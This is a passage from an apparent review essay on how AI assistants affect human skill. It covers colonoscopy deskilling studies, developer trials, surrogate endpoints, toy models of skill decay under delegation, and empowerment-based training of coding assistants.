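The later patients were slightly different, with a median age of 59 instead of 62 and a higher proportion of men. Men have more adenomas, so that change should have raised the detection rate, while the lower age should have reduced it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for being over 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. Age alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to account for all of it. A three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller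 shift.

Unrecorded differences are more worrying. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the extra patients may have been at lower risk. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier doctors may also have been more tired or had less time. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Rushed examinations would lower the detection rate even if the doctors had lost no skill.

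The small number of doctors is another problem. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Five people therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall drop, and something particular to them, such as a new schedule, could have caused much of it. But the rate fell at all four centers and for most of the doctors, so a problem at one center can't fully explain the drop.

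*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also reports critics' objection that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly in the study, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is close to the 21% relative fall in the detection rate. The fall wasn't statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but they are so rare that the data couldn't rule out a drop of nearly half.

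Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose an ability in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this change "skill reallocation". Doctors who expect the AI to mark growths may spend less effort scanning for them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. That would be dangerous only when the system is off. In their reply to the letters, the Polish team described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

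### A prospective trial with a different answer

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they don't require a laboratory report. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

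| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods, so Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that the doctors had gained or lost skill.

But they can't rule out a moderate loss. The raw counts for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. If the two studies' outcomes were interchangeable, a true loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both. A simple trial would need about 3,400 examinations in each group to reliably detect a fall from 28% to 25%, and more to account for the similarity between examinations by the same doctor.

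The Norwegian study also had no separate control group. For the less experienced doctors, the last period came on average about 17 months after the first, and they might have improved over that time without AI. If so, a rate that looks stable could hide a loss. Three of these less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors might still wait for the AI's markers on days without AI, but this habit might fade once the system is permanently removed.

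*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, is harder to fit into this account. Their hospital installed AI in half its examination rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it, as the Polish doctors did. According to an editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, unaided detection didn't decline over three years, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But the study covered only one hospital, the research team included developers of the AI system, and doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

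Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely, at least over the periods they cover. A smaller drop in vigilance on days without AI is still plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. It lists seasonal variation and changes in patients among other possible explanations for that study's result.

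A better trial would choose at random which hospitals get the AI, and later take it away from some of them. Random assignment is practical on a large scale. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies that compared 42 randomly selected US veterans' hospitals and clinics with AI to 97 without it. If some of the 42 now switched the system off, researchers could compare their doctors with doctors who had never had it, over the same months.

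### When almost everyone uses AI

An AI tool's effect is relatively easy to isolate in colonoscopy because the tool does one thing, the hospital controls when it is on, and many doctors have never used such a tool. Almost none of this is true of general-purpose chatbots.

People who have never used AI are becoming harder to find. Margondai and colleagues cite a national survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Non-users are a poor control group because they tend to differ from users in age, work and interest in technology. Researchers can still assign people to work without AI, but only people who agree to it.

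Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on experienced programmers' tasks. It found that AI made them about 20% slower. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that significantly more developers declined to take part this time because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated speedup too low.

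For example, suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and the other half 10%, so the average saving is 25%. If everyone in the first half refuses to take part, the trial will find a saving of 10%. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026).

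Refusals would also distort estimates of AI's effect on skills, and researchers might not know in which direction. The developers who refuse to work without AI may be those whose unaided skills have faded most, in which case the trial would miss the largest losses. Or they may have kept their skills but dislike working slowly.

Researchers could instead ask current users to stop for a month, but this would only measure how their performance changes after they stop. If the doctors in the invented example improved from 62% to 68% after a month without the tool, we couldn't say whether they had fully recovered, because we wouldn't know that they had started at 70%.

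Comparing two versions of an assistant avoids much of this, since nobody has to give up AI. A developer can find out whether version A leaves people more skilled than version B, even when it is too late to compare either version with no AI at all.

### Choices, rival products and moving targets

Researchers can randomly assign who gets an AI assistant, but users still choose how to use it. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service agents on Alibaba's e-commerce platform, agents could adopt, modify or ignore the AI's suggestions. The assistant made them faster. Customer ratings rose most for agents who had started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who had started with the highest. The experiment measures the effect of having the assistant, but it can't show how much use is best, because the agents chose how much to use it.

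Researchers can get around this partly by randomizing a nudge. Suppose a company shows some students a button that offers hints instead of answers, and the share who use hints rises from 10% to 30%. If average test scores rise by 0.02 standard deviations, then:

**effect of using hints = 0.02 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10 standard deviations**

This is the effect on students who used hints because of the button, and it may not apply to students who ignored the button. The calculation also assumes that the button affected scores only by getting students to use hints, and that it didn't discourage anyone from using them. Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies the random error by five, so the company would need a very large sample.

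Most people can also choose between several AI systems, so if a company withholds its assistant from a control group, many people in that group will use a competitor's. Suppose that regular use of any assistant lowers unaided skill by 8 points, and that 60% of the control group switch to a rival product. The measured difference between the groups would then be 3.2 points. That is a fair estimate of the effect of adding this company's product when others are available. But it greatly understates the effect of using any assistant at all, and every company could run the same experiment and truthfully report a small effect.

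AI systems also change during a study. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial, and they acknowledge that large language models don't fit this assumption, partly because they can adapt to each user. A year-long study of a chatbot may cover several versions, so its result is an average over products that no longer exist. Freezing one version would fix this, but most people would have stopped using that version by the time the results came out.

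Finally, one person's use of AI affects other people. A student without a chatbot can copy from a friend who has one, and a teacher may rewrite the homework for the whole class because a few students are cheating. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing whole sites when such effects are likely. Randomizing by site makes samples much less informative, because people at the same site resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, 1,000 students in ten schools provide about as much information as 92 students chosen independently.

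Even a whole school or company may be too small a unit to compare. If employers hire fewer junior programmers because AI can do their work, young people will lose the chance to practice whether or not they use AI themselves. No comparison between schools or companies in the same job market would detect this loss, because it affects both groups.

### Outages as experiments

An unexpected outage takes an assistant away from all its users at once, including those who would never volunteer to work without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such outages in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the customer-support study that Brosch and colleagues cite. The study covered more than 5,000 agents, and about 1,600 of them got access at different times to an assistant that suggested replies during chats. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before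 they got it. These gains were larger for agents who had used it longer, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions.

If a company only compares its users during an outage with the same users on a normal day, it measures how much they rely on the tool. For the doctors in the invented example, that would be a fall of 20 points, even though their skill had declined by only 8. A company whose users had learned a lot could also see a large fall. To estimate the skilling effect, researchers also need to know how people who had never used the tool would have done at the time of the outage. This was easier to estimate in this study because most of the agents never got the assistant and the rest got it at different times.

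Comparisons that use outages have their own biases. If a system fails because demand is unusually high, the chats during the outage may be harder or more rushed than usual. Because outages are usually short, people may put off difficult work until the tool is back. If a public chatbot went down, many users would switch to a competitor or take a break, so those who kept working without one would not be typical. Handling chats quickly is also only one part of being good at customer support.

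People can also lose skills while a tool does the work. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who lost their automated system after using it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The results may differ because the support agents saw the assistant's suggestions and decided what to send, whereas the accountants' system did the tasks for them, although the lengths of time were also very different.

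### What schools learned from scoring teachers

Education researchers have spent decades on a similar problem, which is how much of a pupil's progress to credit to one teacher. Value-added models predict each pupil's test score from earlier scores and other information, such as family income. Then, in its simplest form:

**value added = average of (actual score − predicted score)**

The average covers all of a teacher's pupils. A company or a school district could calculate the same average over an AI system's users without a control group.

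Pupils aren't assigned to teachers at random. If a principal gives the most motivated children to one teacher, they may score higher than predicted whoever teaches them. Jesse Rothstein tested for this problem in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what children learned in fourth grade, so a sound model should show no such effect. Using data from North Carolina, Rothstein found that several common models showed large effects of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade progress, which meant the estimates were reflecting differences between the children.

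Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff replied that sorting pupils in this way need not bias value-added scores much, as long as the model accounts for earlier test results. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (2014), they used school and tax records for more than a million children to check what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. If value-added scores are accurate, average test scores in a grade should rise by the predicted amount when a high-scoring teacher arrives. The actual rise was within about 3% of the prediction.

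Rothstein later objected that these staff changes tended to happen alongside changes in how well prepared the pupils already were. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff answered that this can happen without bias, because the value-added scores and the pupils' earlier results partly come from the same data. The two sides still disagree about how much bias remains.

Both tests would work for AI. An assistant that a student starts using next year can't affect what the student learns this year. If its future users are already scoring higher than predicted, its value-added score partly reflects the kind of student who chooses it. When a school district replaces one assistant with another for everybody, researchers could check whether scores change by the predicted amount.

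AI systems would probably do worse on these tests than teachers, because schools assign children to classes, while people choose their own assistants and decide how much to use them, often for reasons related to how fast they are learning. A motivated student may pick a demanding tutor, and a struggling one may pick an assistant that gives answers. Earlier test scores will capture only part of that difference.

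Value-added scores also compare teachers with one another, not with having no teacher. If every popular assistant lowered its users' unaided skill by the same amount, the predictions would already include the loss, and each assistant would score zero.

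## Predicting effects over years from measurements over weeks

Some of the outcomes that matter most, such as whether a student becomes a good engineer, take too many years to appear for developers to train on them. Developers need a surrogate, which is an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. For example, a month after people start using an AI, developers could test them without it and use the scores to predict their ability in five years.

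### What makes a surrogate valid

Medical researchers have used surrogates for decades. A cancer trial may measure whether tumors shrink, because waiting to see who survives would take too long. But a surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice argued that it should capture the whole connection between the treatment and the outcome. Once we know a person's surrogate, knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict what happens to them:

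**P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)**

Prentice's condition requires a surrogate, such as a test score, to account for the treatment's whole effect on the long-term outcome. Suppose two groups of students score 70% on an algebra test a month after a course, one having learned with an AI tutor and the other with a textbook. The test meets the condition only if both groups do equally well in later courses. If the AI group knows as much algebra but gives up sooner on hard problems, it will do worse in those courses than its scores predict.

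### The surrogate index

One test will rarely capture everything that matters, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs data on two groups of people. The first group is in the experiment, so researchers know who got the treatment and have the early measurements, but the long-term outcome hasn't happened yet. The second group is from the past, and researchers have both the same early measurements and the long-term outcome for them.

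The researchers use data on people from the past to find a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measurements. They then apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average prediction for the control group.

Here is an invented example. Suppose records of former students show that each standard deviation on a delayed algebra test predicts 0.5 standard deviations on an exam three years later, and each standard deviation of persistence predicts another 0.3. In a trial, an AI tutor raises algebra scores by 0.20 and lowers persistence by 0.10. Then:

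**predicted effect = 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.07 standard deviations**

A developer who had measured only algebra would have predicted at least 0.10.

The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. The treatment must be as good as randomly assigned, which a randomized trial ensures. The early measurements must together meet Prentice's condition. The relationship between the early measurements and the outcome must be the same in both sets of people, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The two sets of data can't be used to test these assumptions, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same person.

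Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training program that had tracked people for nine years. They hid the long-term results at one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. With six quarters of early data, they came close to the true nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of direct measurement. The estimate is more precise because the index ignores changes in employment unrelated to the early results, but this precision is useful only if the assumptions are true.

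This was a fairly easy case, since the researchers were predicting employment largely from earlier employment. Predicting an AI tutor's effect on earnings would be harder. The people whose earnings at 30 we already know learned algebra before ChatGPT existed, and algebra may matter more or less for earnings once AI can do it. Comparability is therefore doubtful for the outcomes that take longest to observe.

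People also keep using an assistant after the trial ends. A test at one month can't capture the effect of the next two years of use, so Prentice's condition can fail even if the test measures skill perfectly.

### When the surrogate improves and people die

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their heart often produces extra beats. Drugs could suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

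The trial first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and randomized only the 75% whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989), so the surrogate had already improved for everyone in the comparison. Half of them stayed on a drug and half got a placebo. The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on these two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, and the researchers didn't know why.

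Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways this can happen, and each could plausibly occur with an AI tutor.

The treatment may do harm through effects that don't involve the surrogate. For example, a tutor could raise test scores while making students less persistent, and the lost persistence could matter more in the long run than the higher scores.

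A third factor may also affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Motivated students score well on quizzes and do well later, so quiz scores predict success even if the quizzes measure little that matters. A tutor that raises the scores without making students more motivated will then look better than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how the same problem can lead a digital product to increase engagement while losing customers.

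Finally, the treatment may improve the surrogate for people whose outcome doesn't depend on the surrogate. Suppose a tutor raises half the class's scores by 10 points by teaching shortcuts that are useless later, and lowers the other half's by 4 points by confusing them. The average score rises by 3 points, but average ability falls.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* explains the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's suggestion to ask, before trusting a surrogate, whether each of these three possibilities is likely. We can be more confident in the surrogate if all three are unlikely. That is hard to conclude for AI assistants, because Liu and colleagues found some evidence that people give up sooner after losing access to one.

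### Professors, kindergartens and later life

Education has some of the best long-term evidence on whether early test scores predict what people can do later. The US Air Force Academy is a useful place to study this because it assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take a fixed sequence of courses. Random assignment avoids the main objection to value-added scores.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, found that students whose professors got good results in the first mathematics course tended to do worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of more experienced and better qualified professors tended to do worse at first and better later. Students' ratings of their professors rose with current results but predicted later results poorly.

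Some professors may have taught closely to the exam, while others spent time on ideas that the exam didn't cover but later courses needed. Whatever the reason, a developer who chose between AI tutors by their end-of-course results could easily pick the wrong one. A better early measure would be how well students learn the next topic without the AI, since that depends on what they understood and would take only a few more weeks to measure.

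Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 12,000 Tennessee kindergartners to classrooms in the 1980s, complicates this advice. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) followed the children into adulthood. It measured the quality of each child's classroom by their classmates' test scores at the end of the year. Children from better classrooms scored higher at first, and although this advantage faded in later grades, they earned more as adults.

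Harvard Magazine's *Charts of economist Raj Chetty's findings about kindergarten teachers' influence* shows that kindergarten quality raised these children's earnings by much more than the small differences in their later test scores predicted. A researcher who had tested them only in eighth grade would have concluded that kindergarten quality made almost no difference. The early scores predicted the earnings gains better, even though the later scores were closer in time to the outcome.

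Some of the benefit probably came from qualities that the tests didn't measure. Chetty and colleagues found that gains in noncognitive measures, such as effort and behavior, lasted after the gains in test scores had faded. According to J-PAL, a research center that studies antipoverty programs, these noncognitive gains explained more of the increase in earnings than test scores did.

A skill gain or loss from using AI may therefore still have done some good or harm even if it fades after a year. Developers should measure persistence and willingness to try hard problems along with skill, and keep the early results when later ones arrive. But STAR doesn't show that every early gain leads to later benefits. The same study found no significant effect of smaller classes on earnings at age 27, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

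### What online companies have learned

Internet companies run thousands of short experiments a year but care about what their users will do much later, so they have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

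This is encouraging, but two months is still short, and the outcomes were things like whether people kept using the service, not what they could do without it. The exceptions are also worrying, because reversals were more common when a company changed the quality of what people saw. Facebook once removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. An assistant that hands over finished answers might follow the same pattern, with users happier at first and worse off later.

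The size of an effect can change a lot even when its direction doesn't. In an advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. A developer choosing between two tutors may only need to know which is better, but training on Q + w × ΔK also requires the size of the effect.

A surrogate index can improve on raw early results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on the first month of data gave estimates indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers based on their raw early revenue did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

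The workshop's experts preferred to build surrogates from past long-term experiments rather than from records of ordinary users, because active users differ from inactive ones in too many ways. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in the index, and those experiments have to resemble the new one. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can make that prediction fail by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Results from tutors that give hints may be of little use in predicting the effects of coding assistants that write whole programs.

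Some long experiments are necessary, if only to check that the surrogate predicts long-term effects. Very few such experiments exist for AI's effects on skill.

### How long AI studies have followed people

Most studies of AI and skill test people the same day. Contractor and Reyes retested their 211 participants after a week, when most of the initial gain of 0.27 standard deviations remained, according to Fan.

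Fan also describes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with 120 people, who took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied traditionally. If the two groups were the same size, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about half a standard deviation or larger.

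These two results involved different people, material and ways of using AI, so together they don't show that AI helps for a week and hurts after six. We would need to test the same groups repeatedly to learn how an effect changes.

A school trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, lasted two years and found small gains. The longer records come from studies without random assignment. The colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years. After ChatGPT came out, students on the commercial mathematics platform spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their retention scores fell on supervised tests while rising on unsupervised ones. Fan also cites competitive programming data in which signs of heavy reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains for people who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not for those who used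 it as a complement.

Some existing trials could be extended with little extra work. For example, the Taipei schools that took part in the Python course will have their students' later grades. Comparing those grades between the groups would show whether the 0.15 advantage on the final exam predicted higher grades later.

### A toy model of practice and delegation

Without long experiments, researchers can try to work out the future from a theory of how skill changes. The usual assumption is that people gain skill by practicing and lose it by delegating. Here is a toy model with invented numbers. Skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, and h is the share of tasks that a person does without AI:

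**change in skill per month = 0.10 × h × (1 − s) − 0.05 × (1 − h) × s**

The first term is what people learn from practice, which shrinks as they approach mastery. The other is what they forget by delegating, which grows with how much they know. Skill settles where the two are equal:

**long-run skill = 0.10h / (0.10h + 0.05(1 − h))**

Someone who does 80% of the tasks themselves settles at 0.89, and someone who does 30% settles at 0.46. If both start at 0.60, they diverge slowly:

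| | 80% practice | 30% practice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.035 |
| After 1 year | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| After 2 years | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Long run | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The difference after one month is 8% of its eventual size, so a short trial could easily miss it. But extending the first month's trend in a straight line would give a difference of 0.84 after two years, more than twice the true figure.

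Even a perfect measurement of the difference after one month would not be enough to predict the long-run difference. If people learned at a rate of 0.16 and forgot at 0.01, the difference after a month would still be 0.035, but the two people would eventually reach 0.98 and 0.87. The heavy delegator would become quite skilled, and the final difference would be only 0.11. Researchers could tell this case from the earlier one by checking whether the heavy delegator's score is rising or falling. Over one month, it would rise by about 0.015 in this case and fall by about 0.01 in the earlier one, but the practice people get from taking a test twice could easily hide changes this small.

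### When people delegate more because the AI is better

The toy model fixes how much people delegate. Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* lets delegation rise or fall depending on whether the AI or the person does better. If delegation is held fixed and people forget at half the rate they learn, their model settles at the same level as the toy model. When delegation can change, a person in the model eventually either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses the skill.

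Small differences at the start can decide which outcome a person reaches. With the paper's default settings, the AI has a skill of 0.5 and people forget twice as fast as they learn. For someone whose skill is also 0.5, the threshold is delegating a third of their work. A person who starts by delegating 30% ends up fully skilled, while one who starts at 36% ends up with no skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, anyone no more skilled than the AI who delegates more than about 11% ends up in the low-skill group.

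If people behave like this, a skill test alone would be a poor surrogate, because two people with identical scores could end up with opposite outcomes if one delegates slightly more. The early measurements would also have to include how much people rely on the AI, and even then it would be hard to predict the outcome for anyone near the line between the two.

The extreme outcomes come from the model's assumptions, which leave out people who keep practicing because they enjoy a skill or expect to need it. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn something from the AI's work, the model still has a low-skill outcome, but skill no longer falls to zero. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites another model, by Caosun and Aral, in which someone who foresees the loss of skill may still rationally accept it.

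In Singh and colleagues' own model, a firm decides how much work to leave to the AI and how much to give to workers, whose skill it needs when the AI fails. If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If workers can leave for jobs that teach them more, the firm may give the most practice to its more skilled workers instead. The same AI system could therefore have different long-run effects on skill in two companies, so a developer can't predict those effects from the system alone.

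### Which numbers come from data

The learning and forgetting rates in these models don't come from data on people using AI. The toy model's rates are invented, and Singh and colleagues' results are theoretical. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate the rates in their model, but demonstrate the procedure on made-up data covering four periods of 50 tasks each.

Some of the inputs would be easy to get. Logs show roughly how much people delegate, and benchmarks show how good the AI is. Experiments with logic puzzles, such as Wu and colleagues', show how much people improve with less than an hour of practice. The rate of forgetting is much harder to estimate, because it requires testing people who have delegated for months. Psychologists have studied how people forget skills they stop using altogether, but someone who delegates still sees the answers and may do some of the work, so they may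 forget more slowly.

Researchers also can't estimate skill from the tasks people choose to do themselves. If people delegate the hard ones and keep the easy ones, they look more skilled than they are. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend randomly choosing some tasks for people to do without AI.

### Regular periods without AI

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose making such tests routine. They would switch the AI off at intervals, measure how well people do, and calculate what they call the Human Cognitive Drift Rate:

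**drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between them**

They would then make people's work with the AI as good as possible without letting drift fall below zero. This avoids having to choose the weight w, since no improvement in the work could justify a loss of skill. So far they have tried this only in a computer simulation.

But drift doesn't account for how skills would have changed without the AI. The condition is therefore too weak for students, who may keep improving but more slowly than they otherwise would, and too strict for older workers whose scores decline for unrelated reasons. The limit should apply to the skilling effect instead, although that is harder to measure.

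Some institutions already have people work without AI to preserve their skills. Singh and colleagues list methods for this, including AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to the AI, and asking people to commit to a judgment before they consult it. Employers could also use the unaided cases to test those skills.

But testing people on tasks without AI also gives them practice, which changes the skill being measured. In the toy model, suppose an employer randomly makes 5% of tasks AI-free for someone who does 30% of the work themselves. That person now practices on 33.5% of tasks and settles at a skill of 0.50 instead of 0.46. The people tested most would then be more skilled than everyone else, and their scores would understate the harm. The employer could check for this by testing another random group only once or twice a year.

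Scattering AI-free tasks through the week would give a fair sample of the work, but people might do badly on them simply because they expected help. The Polish endoscopists, who switched between days with and without AI, may have had this problem. Longer periods without AI would give people time to readjust, but more output would be lost.

A company could test the same randomly chosen users every few months. After two years, it could check whether their scores in the first month had predicted their later ones. It would have to keep testing people who had stopped using its product, because they may have left for reasons connected to the product's effect on their skills.

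## Calculating human power from a model instead of testing people

Testing the same people for years is expensive. Some researchers would instead calculate how much power a person has, using a model of the person and their surroundings. An assistant could repeat the calculation before every action and choose whatever raises the number, without knowing what the person wants.

### What a person's actions can change

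The best-known quantity of this kind is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

**empowerment = the largest possible I(A; S′)**

A is the person's action, S′ is the later state, and I is their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing among the available actions. Engineers call the result channel capacity and use it to calculate how much data a phone line can carry.

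Suppose a person has four actions, and each reliably leads to a different outcome. Their empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the actions led to only two different outcomes, it would be 1 bit. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out that it is zero if every action leads to the same state. Empowerment is also lower when actions are unreliable. If two actions each produce the intended outcome 90% of the time and the other outcome 10% of the time, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

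Empowerment, like any simple count of options, doesn't measure whether the options are worth having. If someone can take any of four good jobs, adding four that nobody would want raises their empowerment from 2 bits to 3.

Researchers can limit this problem by choosing which parts of the world count toward empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls the rule for selecting these parts a sensor. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to increase their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game. The agents learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear. The researchers counted only what the agents carried. If health had counted, an agent could have gained empowerment by learning to make itself sicker.

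*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that the measure covers what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. This has the same appeal as Sen's capability approach, but the maximum is very hard to compute in a large environment. People who build assistants therefore often use effective empowerment, which is based on what the person tends to do. Someone who could order any of four lunches but always orders the same one has 2 bits of potential empowerment and no effective empowerment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on an estimate of effective empowerment. Roughly, their assistant earns more reward when knowing the person's action makes the future easier to predict.

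### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) adapted the idea to coding assistants, which often begin a suggestion well but then keep writing and make choices that the user wanted to make. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop.

Empower starts with a finished program and cuts it off at a random point. A language model then calculates the probability of the program's next word, then of the next two words together, and so on. This probability shrinks as the continuation gets longer. Empower keeps the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to write exactly that much.

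A user's next word can't carry more information about the finished program than there was uncertainty about the word, and this limits how much empowerment the user gets from writing it. Writing predictable text therefore gives the user little influence, so the assistant may as well do it. However, the model's uncertainty only shows where the user has a choice, not whether the choice is important. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

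The training data covered 4,138 programming-contest problems. Although the method is meant to learn from human writing, a language model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept the wrong ones. They then tested the assistants on newer problems, with the same language model playing the programmer. This table gives the share of problems solved:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best alternative |
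|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, although its lead in the fifth is within the margin of error. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but only one pairing in its tables shows a gain of about that size. The tables don't include results for the simulated programmers working alone, so we can't tell whether the assistants helped them or just hindered them less.

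Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant that could write up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, without knowing which was which. Each person worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then on the same problem for 15 minutes with each assistant. Fourteen (78%) said they would rather use Empower. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%.

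Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. But Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so people accepted fewer in total (about 17, compared with 21). They later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion from Empower and 12.9 from the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, which could account for that difference. People may simply have liked an assistant that interrupted less.

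The threshold was also much looser in the human study. A continuation had to be only about 6% likely, a setting that pilot participants had liked, compared with at least about 80% in the simulations. The assistant had therefore learned to keep writing well past the point where the model gave the continuation a high probability.

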